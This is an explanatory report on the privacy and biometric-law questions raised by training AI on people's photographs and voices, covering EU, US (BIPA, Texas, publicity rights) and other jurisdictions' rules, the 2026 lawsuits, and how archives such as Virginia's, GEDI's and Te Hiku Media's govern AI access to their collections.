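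Supporters want legal certainty above all. In *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), the think tank CERRE judged the Commission's version a real gain because it would remove uncertainty that has held back AI development in Europe. White reports that Thomas Byrne, Ireland's European affairs minister, said the whole package would cut compliance costs and boost innovation. Certainty would help most with sensitive data. Courts may reject the EDPB's reliance on a ruling about search engines, and a statutory exception would remove the need for it. The case for the general rule is weaker, since regulators already accept AI development as a legitimate interest and the difficult balancing of interests would remain.

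None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can negotiate with the Council and the Commission only after that. Ströbele Romero reports that members have proposed more than 1,500 amendments and that the two lead negotiators disagree. The Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand rules out compromises on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla calls for real deregulation and says Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data.

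### The ban on scraping faces for recognition

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has banned AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of face images from the internet or CCTV footage. Nobody may sell such a system in the EU, put it into service for this purpose or use it. A developer cannot avoid the ban by arguing that its interests outweigh those of the people shown. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

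Scraping is untargeted if the software gathers as many faces as it can, as Clearview's does, and targeted if it looks for pictures of one particular person. The ban is also limited to databases for recognising people. In guidelines from February 2025, the Commission explained that the ban doesn't cover collections used only to train or test models, if nobody is identified, and gave the example of a generator that draws fictitious people. The ban therefore doesn't affect the company in Lyon.

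This leaves a gap for face recognition research. A laboratory that scrapes a million faces to teach a network how to compare them could argue that it is building a training set, not a database to search. But a user who computes face templates from a public training set can search it for a particular person. The GDPR still applies to the laboratory. If the templates serve to identify people uniquely, they are special category data, and the laboratory can't call them incidental because it creates them deliberately.

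### Britain, Brazil and Japan

Britain kept the GDPR's three-part test for legitimate interest when it left the EU. In December 2024 the ICO concluded that legitimate interest is the only ground available for training generative AI on scraped data, and that developers must explain why they couldn't collect the data another way. A 2025 statute lets controllers skip the balancing test for a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, such as preventing crime, but the list doesn't include AI training.

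Brazil's data protection law also allows the use of personal data for a legitimate interest, unless the data are sensitive. Anyone using publicly accessible data must consider why they were made public. The Brazilian regulator was firmer with Meta than the court in Cologne was. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilian users' posts, with a daily fine of 50,000 reais. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta had agreed to notify users, make it easier to object and temporarily leave out the data of people under 18. That last promise would do little for the child in Jordan's picture if it covered only minors' own accounts, because an adult posted the picture.

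Japan is more permissive with ordinary photographs. A company there generally needs neither consent nor a balancing test to collect personal information, but it has to specify a purpose and either announce it or tell the people concerned. It does need consent to collect sensitive information such as medical history, with exceptions that include information the person has made public. In June 2023 the regulator warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive information for machine learning without consent, and to remove any it collected by accident as soon as possible. In 2025 the regulator proposed dropping the consent requirement for publicly available sensitive data used only to produce statistics, a category that would include some AI training. The GDPR's allowance for statistics is less useful to a developer, because it doesn't by itself lift the ban on using sensitive data.

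## Claims by people shown in training data in United States courts

The company in Lyon needs a legal ground under the GDPR before it copies an identifiable face. A company in Los Angeles usually needs none, because Congress has never passed a general privacy law. Federal statutes cover particular kinds of records, such as those of hospitals, schools and federal agencies, and leave most of the rest to the states. About twenty states have general privacy laws, but these tend to exempt public information, and almost none of them lets individuals sue over how a company uses their data. (The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, has made some companies delete models, but individuals can't bring its cases.)

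People who find their faces in a dataset therefore look for a narrower state law. They have most often used Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), because it lets individuals sue and sets minimum damages for each person.

### What BIPA requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) requires a private company to notify a person in writing and get their written release before obtaining their "biometric identifier". The notice must say that the company is collecting or storing the identifier, for what purpose and for how long. A parent can sign the release for a child. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. It may not sell the data, and it may share them only with consent or in a few other cases. The Act has no balancing test, so a developer can't argue that its interests outweigh those of the person scanned.

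The statute defines an identifier as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. It excludes photographs, X-rays and other medical images, so a case like I-MED's would fail immediately. It also covers "biometric information", which is information based on an identifier and used to identify someone, but not information derived from excluded items such as photographs.

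Companies have argued that a face scan made from a photograph is derived from that photograph and so falls outside the law. In *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2021), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington rejected this argument, as every earlier court had. The law excludes derived material only from its definition of biometric information, whereas a scan of face geometry is a biometric identifier regardless of what the software scanned. The judge also held that downloading somebody else's dataset of face scans counts as obtaining them.

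The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) does not stop a developer from copying a photo of a child, but it requires the parents' written release before the developer computes a face template from the photo.

The harder dispute is over which measurements BIPA covers. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man who had never used Facebook sued over pictures of him that friends had uploaded. Facebook's software had turned each face into a string of numbers, compared the numbers with users' stored templates, and then discarded them. The federal appeals court for the western states held that BIPA also protects people without accounts, but ruled against him because he had not shown that the numbers could identify him.

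A face recognition developer computes templates to tell people apart. An image generator also converts pictures into numbers during training, but those numbers describe the whole picture, and nobody normally uses them to recognise anyone. Under the reasoning in *Zellmer*, a plaintiff suing over an image generator would have to show that the numbers could be used to recognise people. The ruling doesn't bind courts in Illinois, where most of the new suits are.

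### Damages per person

A plaintiff who wins can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual loss if that is greater. Employees of the burger chain White Castle scanned their fingerprints to see their payslips, and in 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion.

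The Illinois legislature changed the law in August 2024 so that a person can recover at most once if a company repeatedly collects the same data by the same method. The law blog Practical Privacy gives the example of an employee who scans a finger at a time clock every day and would now have one claim. For a developer who negligently computed five face templates for each of 10,000 Illinois residents, total damages would fall from $50 million to $10 million.

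Even $10 million is a large award if none of the 10,000 people was harmed, and it could close a small laboratory. The best argument for fixed damages is that a face template has no obvious price, so hardly anyone could sue if they had to prove a financial loss.

### Conduct outside Illinois

Illinois residents Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk had posted thousands of pictures on Flickr. IBM's Diversity in Faces, a dataset of annotated Flickr faces, included at least 61 of Vance's pictures and 24 of Janecyk's. In 2020 they sued IBM, as well as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and FaceFirst, which had allegedly obtained the dataset.

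The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2022) sets out limited evidence about Microsoft. A contractor and an intern had downloaded the dataset, but neither used the facial measurements. The contractor, in Washington state, wanted to compare face recognition products but found that the pictures didn't look enough like passport photographs. The intern, in New York, wanted pictures for a study of how people judge face matches, but looked at the dataset for about half an hour and found that it didn't have several pictures of each person.

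An Illinois statute applies outside the state only if the legislature clearly says so, and BIPA has no such provision. Vance and Janecyk therefore had to show that the events took place "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. They pointed out that they lived there, had uploaded their pictures there and had suffered any harm there. They also argued that Microsoft might have stored encrypted fragments of the dataset in Chicago. The judge ruled for Microsoft without a trial. The relevant part of BIPA governs obtaining data, not storing it, and Microsoft's people had obtained the dataset elsewhere.

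Amazon won on the same day for the same reason. Its staff had accessed the dataset in Washington and Georgia, according to Perkins Coie's *Amazon and Microsoft Win Summary Judgment in Illinois BIPA Lawsuits*. Both companies also argued that BIPA can't require consent from strangers a researcher can't identify, but the judge didn't need to decide that. Inside Privacy reports that Google later won too and that the cases against IBM and FaceFirst ended by agreement.

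These rulings make BIPA a weak remedy for people in public datasets, since most developers who download the datasets are not in Illinois. The rulings are less useful to social networks as a defence, because the judge distinguished an earlier case against Facebook, in which Illinois users had uploaded pictures to Facebook itself, which then scanned them.

### Proving that a picture was used

Vance and Janecyk could at least show that they were in the dataset, because IBM had shared it with outsiders. People who sue over a company's private training data usually can't. According to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*, Meta asked a federal judge in Illinois in November 2026 to dismiss a proposed class action over Facebook and Instagram users' faces, partly because the plaintiffs can't show that it used their particular photographs. (In a class action, a few plaintiffs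 sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.)

This is a serious obstacle because a plaintiff has to state enough facts to make a claim plausible before the court will normally order the company to hand over documents, and those documents may be the only proof. But the Facebook and Instagram users can point to a statement Meta made about a lawsuit over these pictures. InternetUA's *Фото мільйонів людей в Instagram могли використати в Meta* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had been open about using people's information to build its AI products. One can reasonably infer that this information included many public pictures, but not that Meta computed face scans from them, which BIPA also requires the plaintiffs to prove.

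### Exemptions and standing

Meta's motion also relies on BIPA's exemption for financial institutions covered by a federal privacy statute and their affiliates, because Meta has a financial services subsidiary. Federal judges have accepted a similar argument for DePaul and Northwestern universities, dismissing BIPA suits over software that watched students during exams because universities that handle student loans count as financial institutions. But if owning a payments business were enough, many of the largest technology companies could be exempt. BIPA also exempts contractors working for state or local government.

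In federal court, a plaintiff also needs *standing*, which requires a concrete injury and not only a violation of the law. Illinois state courts are less strict. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a mother sue the theme park company Six Flags for taking her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass, although she alleged no further harm.

Federal appeals courts have accepted that taking someone's biometric data without consent is itself an injury, but not every BIPA violation qualifies. In *Thornley v. Clearview AI* (2021), the plaintiffs complained only that Clearview had profited from their data, and the court held that they lacked standing. The plaintiffs wanted this result because Clearview had moved the case to federal court and they preferred state court. A lack of federal standing may therefore change only which court hears a BIPA claim.

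### The suits of 2026

Some of the 2026 suits concern training, others concern what a finished system does with a picture or produces from it, and several concern both. The table shows the latest reported step in each suit, and everything in its middle column is an allegation.

| Suit | What the complaint is about | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram pictures | Training, and matching faces | Motion to dismiss, November |
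| Meta's smart glasses | Training, and staff viewing footage | Bystanders added, August |
| Voice recordings (nine suits) | Training | Apple asked for a single judge, reported in August |
| Grok faceprints | Scanning pictures that users upload | Complaint reported in October |
| SpaceXAI and Stability AI | Output | New plaintiffs joined, July |
| xAI | Output, and training on that output | Complaint reported in August |

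Families from Illinois and California filed the Facebook and Instagram suit on 4 September. Meta's motion to dismiss appears to respond to this suit. The families' lawyers, Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), say that Meta used people's pictures to train the image generators Emu and Muse Image, and to develop NameTag, face recognition software for its smart glasses. NameTag could allegedly compare a face seen through the glasses with faceprints taken from Facebook and Instagram. *Meta sued in class-action lawsuit over using Facebook, Instagram photos* (The News International, 2026) reports that Meta calls the suit meritless and says it has not shipped NameTag to consumers. The NameTag claim fits BIPA better than the image generator claim because the software is meant to recognise people, but an unreleased product has harmed fewer people, if any.

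The smart glasses suit began in California in March. Its central claim, according to Joshua Hong's *‘Feeding the beast’* (2026), is that Meta advertised the glasses as designed for privacy while sending recordings to contractors who viewed and labelled them for AI development. Workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Kenya, told Swedish newspapers that they had seen people undressing and using the bathroom. Meta disputes the allegations.

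On 31 August the plaintiffs added people who had never worn the glasses but had been filmed by someone wearing them. They argue in the amended complaint that even a bystander who agrees to be recorded can't have agreed to "the mass amalgamation of their data". Buyers can complain that Meta's advertising misled them, but bystanders bought nothing, so they need a law that protects people who are filmed. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said that American privacy laws are designed to protect the wearers instead. The woman who walked past the window at Jordan's party would have the same difficulty.

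Journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators brought the voice suits, all in Chicago. The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit* (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung among the other defendants. Apple's lawyers reply that the plaintiffs "allege only that their recordings are available on the internet". Meta makes the same objection about proof when the claims concern photographs.

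Even with proof, the plaintiffs would need to show that training produced voiceprints. This is probably easier to show against the maker of a voice cloner, which has to capture what makes a speaker distinctive, than against the maker of a transcriber, which mainly has to get the words right. In June, a federal judge in California refused to end an Illinois woman's separate voiceprint suit against Meta. According to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*, the judge found that it was still in dispute whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a way capable of identifying her.

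Cesar Padilla, an Illinois resident, says he uploaded selfies to the Grok chatbot and asked for pictures such as a professional headshot. *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (MediaPost, 2026) reports his claim that Grok took faceprints from the selfies without written consent. Proof of use should be simpler in his suit because he gave the company the pictures himself and doesn't have to show that a crawler found them. But his complaint concerns the handling of a user's request, and winning it would do little for people whose pictures somebody else scraped.

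### Training claims and output claims

*Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) describes claims by new plaintiffs that people used tools from SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, and Stability AI to make sexually explicit images of them as children. A plaintiff with such an image may not need to prove that the developer trained on her picture, since a user can supply an ordinary photograph and have the system alter it. The harm is also plain, whereas a training claim often concerns a picture whose use nobody noticed. Her difficulty is showing that the developer is responsible for what its users did.

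The suit against xAI combines the two kinds of claim. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes the allegation that the company reuses abusive images generated by Grok as training data. If that is true, a survivor could become a data subject through a generated image rather than a photograph.

The remedies also differ. A filter that blocks images of a particular person may resolve a claim about output, but it doesn't remove her pictures from the training set. Deleting those pictures wouldn't stop a user from uploading another one.

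### Photobucket and consent by silence

Photobucket, which opened in 2003, was once among the largest photo-hosting sites in America. In April 2024 its chief executive told Reuters that the company was in talks to license its 13 billion photographs and videos for AI training, at prices from five cents to a dollar per photograph. FHIBE's vendors charged more than ten dollars per image.

Users sued Photobucket in a federal court in Colorado that December. They allege that the company emailed people who had long ago abandoned their accounts and led them to accept new terms that allowed it to sell biometric data. According to the suit, Photobucket treated anyone who didn't respond within 45 days as having agreed. The suit also seeks to represent people who appear in the pictures but never had an account.

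If the allegations are right, silence probably wouldn't meet BIPA's requirement for a written release. The 2024 amendment allows electronic signatures, so a click can be enough, but only if the person means to sign. A relative in an old family album hasn't clicked or signed anything, and an account holder can't normally sign for another adult. Still, these plaintiffs may also have trouble showing that anyone trained on their pictures, because the executive described negotiations rather than a sale.

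Terms of use can decide other cases. Law360's *Meta 'Voiceprint' Privacy Suit Turns On Use Terms, Judge Says* reports that in September 2026 a judge in California hearing a suit over Facebook users' voiceprints said the platform's terms would be "controlling". That approach could defeat claims by users, but the terms seem unlikely to bind people who never accepted them.

### Texas's exemption for training

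Texas has had a biometric law since 2009. It covers much the same identifiers as BIPA and requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing the data for a commercial purpose. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, but only the state's attorney general can sue.

Under an amendment in force since 1 January 2026, a company can't assume that people have consented to face scans merely because their pictures are online, unless they posted the pictures themselves. Jordan's upload therefore wouldn't count as the child's consent. The amendment also exempts biometric data used to develop or train an AI system, unless somebody uses the system to identify particular individuals. If a company later uses the training data for another commercial purpose, the law's rules on keeping and destroying the data apply again.

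Texas's statute covers a search engine like Clearview's but not an ordinary image generator, while Illinois leaves that question to the courts. The Texas distinction is sensible if the main danger is being recognised by strangers, but it does not help people who object to the training itself.

### Rights in a likeness or voice

Many states also recognise a *right of publicity*, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. California's statute covers the knowing use of someone's name, voice, photograph or likeness in products or advertising without consent. The plaintiffs in the Facebook and Instagram suit rely on it alongside BIPA. For this claim they don't need to prove that their faces were scanned, but they have to persuade the court that training on a picture counts as using it "in" a product.

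| Law | Who can sue | Sum | Position on AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPA | The person scanned | $1,000 or $5,000, or actual loss if greater | No special exemption |
| Texas biometric law | The attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation | Exempt unless the system identifies individuals |
| California likeness statute | The person depicted | At least $750, plus profits from the use | Unsettled |

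Publicity rights fit claims about output much better. In 1988 the singer Bette Midler won an appeal against Ford's advertising agency, which had hired another singer to imitate her in a commercial. She won even though the agency hadn't used any recording of her voice. Tennessee extended its publicity statute to imitated voices in 2024, and the statute can also apply to tools made mainly to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission.

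The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued the company Lovo in a case similar to Midler's. They had sold recordings through the freelance website Fiverr to buyers who allegedly said the recordings were for academic research and test radio scripts. They later found that Lovo was selling clones of their voices. In July 2025, a federal judge in New York let them pursue claims under the state's publicity and consumer laws but dismissed most of their copyright and trademark claims.

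Lehrman and Sage could hear their own voices in the product. The child in Jordan's picture will probably never see a recognisable copy of it, and an ordinary child's face has little commercial value to prove. A right to one's likeness therefore gives most people in a training set little extra protection unless the system reproduces them.

### What settlements have paid

The largest payments came from lawsuits over Facebook's tag suggestions, a feature that recognised people in users' photographs. Facebook settled an Illinois class action for $650 million. About 1.6 million people claimed a share, and the judge expected each to get at least $345, roughly a third of the minimum damages set by BIPA. Texas sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, in 2022, alleging illegal collection of biometric data and deceptive business practices (Vanian, 2022, *Texas sues Facebook-parent Meta for allegedly collecting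 the ‘most intimate data’*). Meta paid $1.4 billion to settle that case in 2024, and the money went to the state. Clearview's settlement gave the people in its database a claim to part of the company.

These settlements over face scanning were expensive, but they don't establish that training on someone's picture is illegal, because they ended the cases without a ruling on the disputed law. Facebook's cases also concerned a feature that named people, which is much closer to what BIPA plainly covers than an image generator is. The *Vance* cases did concern a dataset, but the companies won because of where they had obtained it and because they hadn't used it.

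Both sides have good reasons to keep settling. A company with five million Illinois users risks at least $5 billion if it loses, and the plaintiffs risk getting nothing if a judge accepts an exemption. Meta's pending motion could end the case against it on such an exemption before any court decides whether training an image generator involves scanning faces.

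## What archives decide when their collections are wanted for AI

People usually sue over training data after a company already has their pictures. An archive can refuse beforehand, and if it holds the only copy of a picture, its refusal may keep that picture out of every dataset. AI companies have started asking for archival material, and Library Journal's *Archiving with AI* reports that some have offered libraries money for digitisation. The Tulane Hullabaloo's *Tulane libraries joins coalition setting standards for AI access to archival material* quotes Leo Lo, dean of libraries at the University of Virginia, who lists unpublished letters, photographic archives and oral histories among the materials the companies want. Many of these exist in only one place.

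### People who never dealt with the archive

Archives get most of their material by gift, purchase, or transfer from an organisation that no longer needs its files. Suppose Jordan, the events photographer, retires and gives 40,000 negatives to a county archive. Jordan signs a *deed of gift*, a contract that makes the archive the owner and records any conditions. The deed usually settles who holds the copyright, and it can also close some files for a number of years or forbid publication of a particular client's pictures.

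People who appear in donated photographs, such as a child at a birthday party or a woman walking past a window, are not parties to the deed of gift, and the archive probably doesn't know their names. The donor could ask for restrictions on their behalf, but the deed protects them only to the extent that the donor considers them. Oral histories are somewhat better in this respect because the speaker has at least agreed to an interview. But speakers also talk about their neighbours and relatives, and a speaker who signed a release in 1985 did not have voice cloning in mind.

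An archive can't always keep its promises to donors. Authors Alliance's *Library and Archives 101* (2026), an essay from an American group that promotes access to knowledge, gives two examples. Litigation forced Boston College to release embargoed records about violence in Northern Ireland. In Michigan, an appeals court ruled that a university library had to release embargoed papers because they were public records.

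### Reading, publishing, searching and training

When a reader asks to see Jordan's negatives in the reading room, one person looks at them and the staff know who it is. If the archive puts scans online, anybody can look at them and keep copies. The yearbook dataset was built from scans copied from library websites.

AI search, or *retrieval*, works differently. Software converts each item into a list of numbers, much as face recognition does with faces, and stores the lists in an index. When a user asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the items with the most similar lists, and passes those items to a language model, which writes an answer that cites them. The originals can stay on the archive's own computers. If the archive deletes an item from the collection and the index, later answers can't draw on it.

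A trained model has no entry for a single picture that could be deleted, and methods for removing one picture's influence are limited. An archive can therefore reasonably allow its collections to be used for retrieval but not for training, or let readers see a picture that it would not put online.

### The Virginia protocol

*The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol* (Lo, 2026) has the most detailed rules for deciding whether to allow AI use of a collection, and other archives can adopt them. The short version is "No access without control". Under the core rule, an archive refuses access to any model that can't later remove what it learned, unless the developer shows in practice that it can trace outputs to individual archival items and credit them, and the archive also has an enforceable contractual right to stop further use.

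By default, archives that follow the protocol allow retrieval systems they control, and narrow models trained mainly on their own collections if they can shut the models down. They refuse to let anyone train general-purpose commercial models on their holdings. Academic researchers need an approved plan for managing the data, and any model that leaves the archive's control counts as external use.

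The protocol also contains a "Right to Stop", which means that if the archive withdraws permission, its partner must stop using the material in new training runs and tests and remove it from search indexes. The archive will also seek the right to have any narrow model built from its collection destroyed. Lo accepts that no company is likely to agree to destroy a large model trained on many sources. If a developer trained such a model using Jordan's negatives in March and the archive withdrew permission in June, the model would stay in use.

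Lo offers two sample clauses for deeds of gift. The standard clause lets the archive use the material in AI tools it controls, such as tools for search and description. The archive promises not to authorise the training of general-purpose models that fail the core rule, and broader training needs a separate written agreement. The restrictive clause requires written consent from the donor, the creator or their representative for any AI training or model development, and rules out general-purpose models altogether. A third clause, for contracts with suppliers, bars a company that scans the negatives from training its own products on them.

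Both gift clauses concern what the archive authorises, but crawlers copy material without permission. Authors Alliance describes how librarians at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill tried blocking crawlers, slowing their requests, installing firewalls and checking visitors' browsers. The crawlers adapted each time, for instance by switching between home internet connections. A donor determined to prevent training would have to ask the archive to keep the scans offline, which would also shut out readers who can't travel.

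Virginia and 11 other universities, including Tulane, have voluntarily committed for 12 months to shared standards for such requests. Older deeds are harder to deal with because they don't mention AI. Where an archive's obligations are unclear, Lo recommends declining uses that create unacceptable uncertainty.

### What the protocol does for the people depicted

The default refusal protects everyone in a collection, including people nobody has identified. Archives following the protocol must also refuse uses that breach privacy expectations, endanger vulnerable people, or enable surveillance or profiling of people in the material. These rules would prevent an archive from giving Jordan's negatives to a company like Clearview.

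But the people in the pictures have no say of their own. Lo provides for consent from donors, creators and the custodians of records, and for agreements with communities. The archive doesn't have to look for the child, tell the parents about a request or remove a picture if they object. If Jordan and the archive agree to broader training, the standard clause requires protections for "the Donor/Creator and the archival organization", but not for the child. Any payment goes to the archive.

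The preference for retrieval also suits donors better than it suits some of the people pictured. A historian wants an answer that cites the original letter, but the woman at the window might object to one that cites the original photograph. If the search tool could match faces, someone could upload a recent picture of her and find the negative, along with the date and place of the party. An image generator trained on the same 40,000 negatives would probably reveal much less about her. An archive could reduce this risk by disabling face matching and letting people pictured ask for removal, but the protocol does not specifically require either.

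### Whether archives should control later use

Dave Hansen, who wrote the Authors Alliance essay, thinks archives shouldn't aim for control. Libraries don't ask biographers to accept a right to destroy their books, and they leave plagiarism to editors and universities. Hansen also argues that the core rule, which requires attribution in training, amounts to a ban because nobody can meet it. Researchers can estimate how much a training example influenced an output, but they can't trace an output through billions of weights to one letter. Retrieval systems already provide citations, so Hansen thinks the rule serves mainly to block a use that its drafters dislike.

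Hansen also has practical objections. A large company has lawyers to negotiate access, while a small research group may give up. A library has to identify all its users to exclude commercial ones. And an archive that hopes to sell access has a reason to keep material off the web.

Hansen would instead restrict only items that pose particular risks, and accepts that archives may need to review their digital collections again because AI could identify people who were previously anonymous. Unlike the core rule, this approach starts with the people who could be hurt. But it depends on somebody finding the risky items, and a county archive may never look at all 40,000 negatives. Hansen relies on fraud, defamation and publicity law to address later harms such as deepfakes, but those laws do little for someone whose picture was only used to train a model. Refusing by default is therefore better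 for people in unexamined collections, although it also prevents useful research on harmless pictures.

Copyright may determine what an archive supplies for AI training before anyone considers privacy. The national library of the Netherlands supplies only public domain material to GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, and restricts commercial use of copyrighted material. Authors Alliance attributes the restriction to the library's agreements with publishers and copyright collecting societies, not to concern for the people described or pictured.

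### GEDI's newspaper archives

European law gives people who appear in an archive some protection, whatever the archive's owner agrees to. In September 2024 the Italian publisher GEDI, which owns *la Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, agreed to share its newspapers' content with OpenAI. According to MediaLaws' *The GEDI-OpenAI Case*, the agreement was meant to let ChatGPT users search GEDI's news and get summaries, and to let OpenAI use the content to train its models and improve its services.

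GEDI told Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, that it was relying on its legitimate interest in journalism. On 27 November the Garante formally warned GEDI that the plan could break the GDPR. Newspaper articles and pictures contain special category data, for which legitimate interest isn't enough. The Garante also doubted that training OpenAI's models counted as GEDI's journalism. It noted that GEDI seemed unable to guarantee people's right to object, which they could exercise only against OpenAI.

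The warning the Garante announced on 29 November concerned a planned use and was not a fine or a final ruling on the agreement. At the time, Hersey (2024) reported in *OpenAI's Italian plan in doubt as watchdog warns GEDI over content deal* that the deal was in doubt and the investigation was continuing.

The EDPB's later reasoning about scrapers that pick up sensitive data by accident would help a publisher very little, because a publisher knows that its crime reports name people and can leave them out. Nor would it be enough for GEDI to drop training and keep the search feature. A chatbot that finds a thirty-year-old court report, summarises it and names the defendant could do that person more harm than a model that had learned Italian grammar from the same page. (The GDPR's allowance for archiving in the public interest is also a poor fit for a company that supplies its archive to a commercial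 chatbot.)

### Te Hiku Media and the Māori recordings

Te Hiku Media is a broadcaster that belongs to five *iwi*, or tribes, in the far north of New Zealand. Since 1990 it has recorded elders and community meetings in Māori, a language with few fluent speakers. In 2018 it received funding to teach computers the language, partly because transcribing its archive by hand was so slow. Te Hiku Media's *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) describes the broadcaster as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. Its licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. Te Hiku does not release the data openly. It handles requests according to Māori custom and returns any benefit to the people the recordings came from.

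*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes an example of control in practice. Te Hiku's engineers increased the training data for its transcription model from about 400 hours to 5,000, and the *word error rate* fell from 27 percent to 10 percent. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In a 200-word news item, errors would fall from 54 to 20.

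One new version scored better than its predecessor, but the language specialists wouldn't let the engineers release it. Speakers in the north often pronounce "wh" as "h", and earlier versions had still transcribed their words correctly. The new one turned *whakamua* ("forward") into the meaningless "haka mua". The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had caused the problem, and fixed it by adding about 90 hours of Māori with regional pronunciations and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between languages. An outside company that looked only at the error rate might have released the faulty version.

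Te Hiku also wanted old broadcasts held for RNZ, the national public broadcaster. Under the terms in RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024), nobody may profit from access to the recordings, and Te Hiku gets only unrestricted material that RNZ has already broadcast, which it may reuse only in ways the parties have agreed. The parties will also review how well the tools handle dialects and old names. This was the first time RNZ had opened its archive for AI development. The archive that holds the recordings first discussed the plan with Māori individuals and iwi.

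The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that Te Hiku's models use only material that people contributed with full consent. For the RNZ recordings, that probably includes consent from communities, because RNZ's announcement describes consultation, not a signed form from every speaker. A community's agreement is better evidence of what the speakers would have wanted than a donor's signature, but it doesn't show what a particular speaker thought.

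OpenAI is not known to have held such talks before it released Whisper, its transcription model, in September 2022. It had trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours (0.2 percent) in Māori. In *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) objected on behalf of Te Hiku's language project, asking where OpenAI had got the recordings, who had given it access, and who had allowed it to release a model built from them. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment, according to Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*.

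On Hugging Face, a user asked for a version of Whisper retrained without Māori (mmitchell, in *Māori language governance & removal*) and was told that only OpenAI had the data needed to retrain it. A developer could block Māori as an output language, but that wouldn't change the model's weights.

Whisper is free, and a learner in London can use it without asking permission, which its defenders can cite in its favour. Te Hiku replies that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open technology, so companies elsewhere would profit first. This objection concerns who benefits from the recordings and who decides how they are used, so it would apply even if no speaker were identifiable. Members of a community may also disagree with each other. A Māori podcaster might be happy for Whisper to be trained on their podcast, and a rule that left the decision to the iwi could override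 that choice.

### Colonial photographs

Colonial officials, missionaries and soldiers photographed people who often could not refuse, including prisoners, people made to undress and the victims of massacres. Almost everyone in pictures from the late nineteenth century is dead, so data protection law generally leaves archives to decide whether the pictures can be used for AI.

Lise Jaillant, Matthew Kidd and Lingjia Zhao examined this decision in *Should sensitive archival images be shown?*, an article in *Archival Science*. According to Zhao (2026), in *New article on AI and sensitive colonial archives*, they interviewed 15 professionals at galleries, libraries, archives and museums in Britain and continental Europe, and tested computer vision on 20 photographs from France's overseas archives. They conclude that AI can help archives find and describe sensitive pictures, but that archivists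 and *source communities*, the peoples the material came from, must decide what to show and how to describe it. Their framework includes warnings, restrictions, a way to have pictures taken down, and clear labels on descriptions written by software.

Fifteen interviews can show how professionals reason, but not how common each view is. The interviewees also work for institutions, so the study is better evidence that archivists want to share authority than it is of what descendants would do with that authority.

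The case for access is that hiding the worst pictures makes colonial rule look milder than it was. Dentler, Jaillant and colleagues, in *Sensitivity and Access*, note that much of the most sensitive material remains undigitised or hard to find. Someone looking for evidence of a massacre, or for a great-grandparent, may not know which box to request. Writing about medical pictures, Jaillant and Aske similarly argue that archives are meant to be used.

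The case for restriction is that putting the pictures online repeats the original exposure for a larger audience and can hurt people who come across them. GLOBALISE's *When Archives Break Hearts*, based on interviews about Dutch colonial archives, describes a child who became physically ill at illustrations of enslaved people. These are individual accounts and don't show how often people react this way. Still, a warning and an extra click would spare many people who don't want to see a picture, and would hardly inconvenience researchers. But a warning doesn't protect the dignity of the person shown, so some communities may prefer to keep a picture for their own members.

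Neither side's argument automatically extends to AI training. A descendant who wants the world to see evidence of a crime needs the picture together with its history, and a training set can easily separate the two. In *‘We can see a savage’*, Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025) studied 3,800 captions that the image generator Midjourney produced for photographs from "human zoos", exhibitions that put colonised people on display. They found the captions disturbing. An archive that published such captions without checking them would insult the people in the photographs again.

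### Using AI to find sensitive pictures

Archives can also use AI to decide what to release. A detector scores each picture for features such as nudity or injury, or scans the caption for names and medical details. Staff then check everything above a chosen score. In *How can we improve the diversity of archival collections with AI?*, Jeff Steward of Harvard Art Museums estimates that software could go through the museums' whole collection a couple of times in a couple of days. Curators there now sometimes discover by chance that a picture shouldn't be online.

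Suppose an archive wants to publish a million photographs, of which 1 percent are sensitive, and staff need 30 seconds to check each photograph. The detectors in this table are hypothetical, and the last column assumes staff make no mistakes.

| Method | Pictures staff check | Staff hours | Sensitive pictures released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff check everything | 1,000,000 | 8,300 | 0 |
| Detector finds 95% of sensitive pictures and wrongly flags 5% of the others | 59,000 | 490 | 500 |
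| Detector finds 99% and wrongly flags 20% of the others | 207,900 | 1,730 | 100 |

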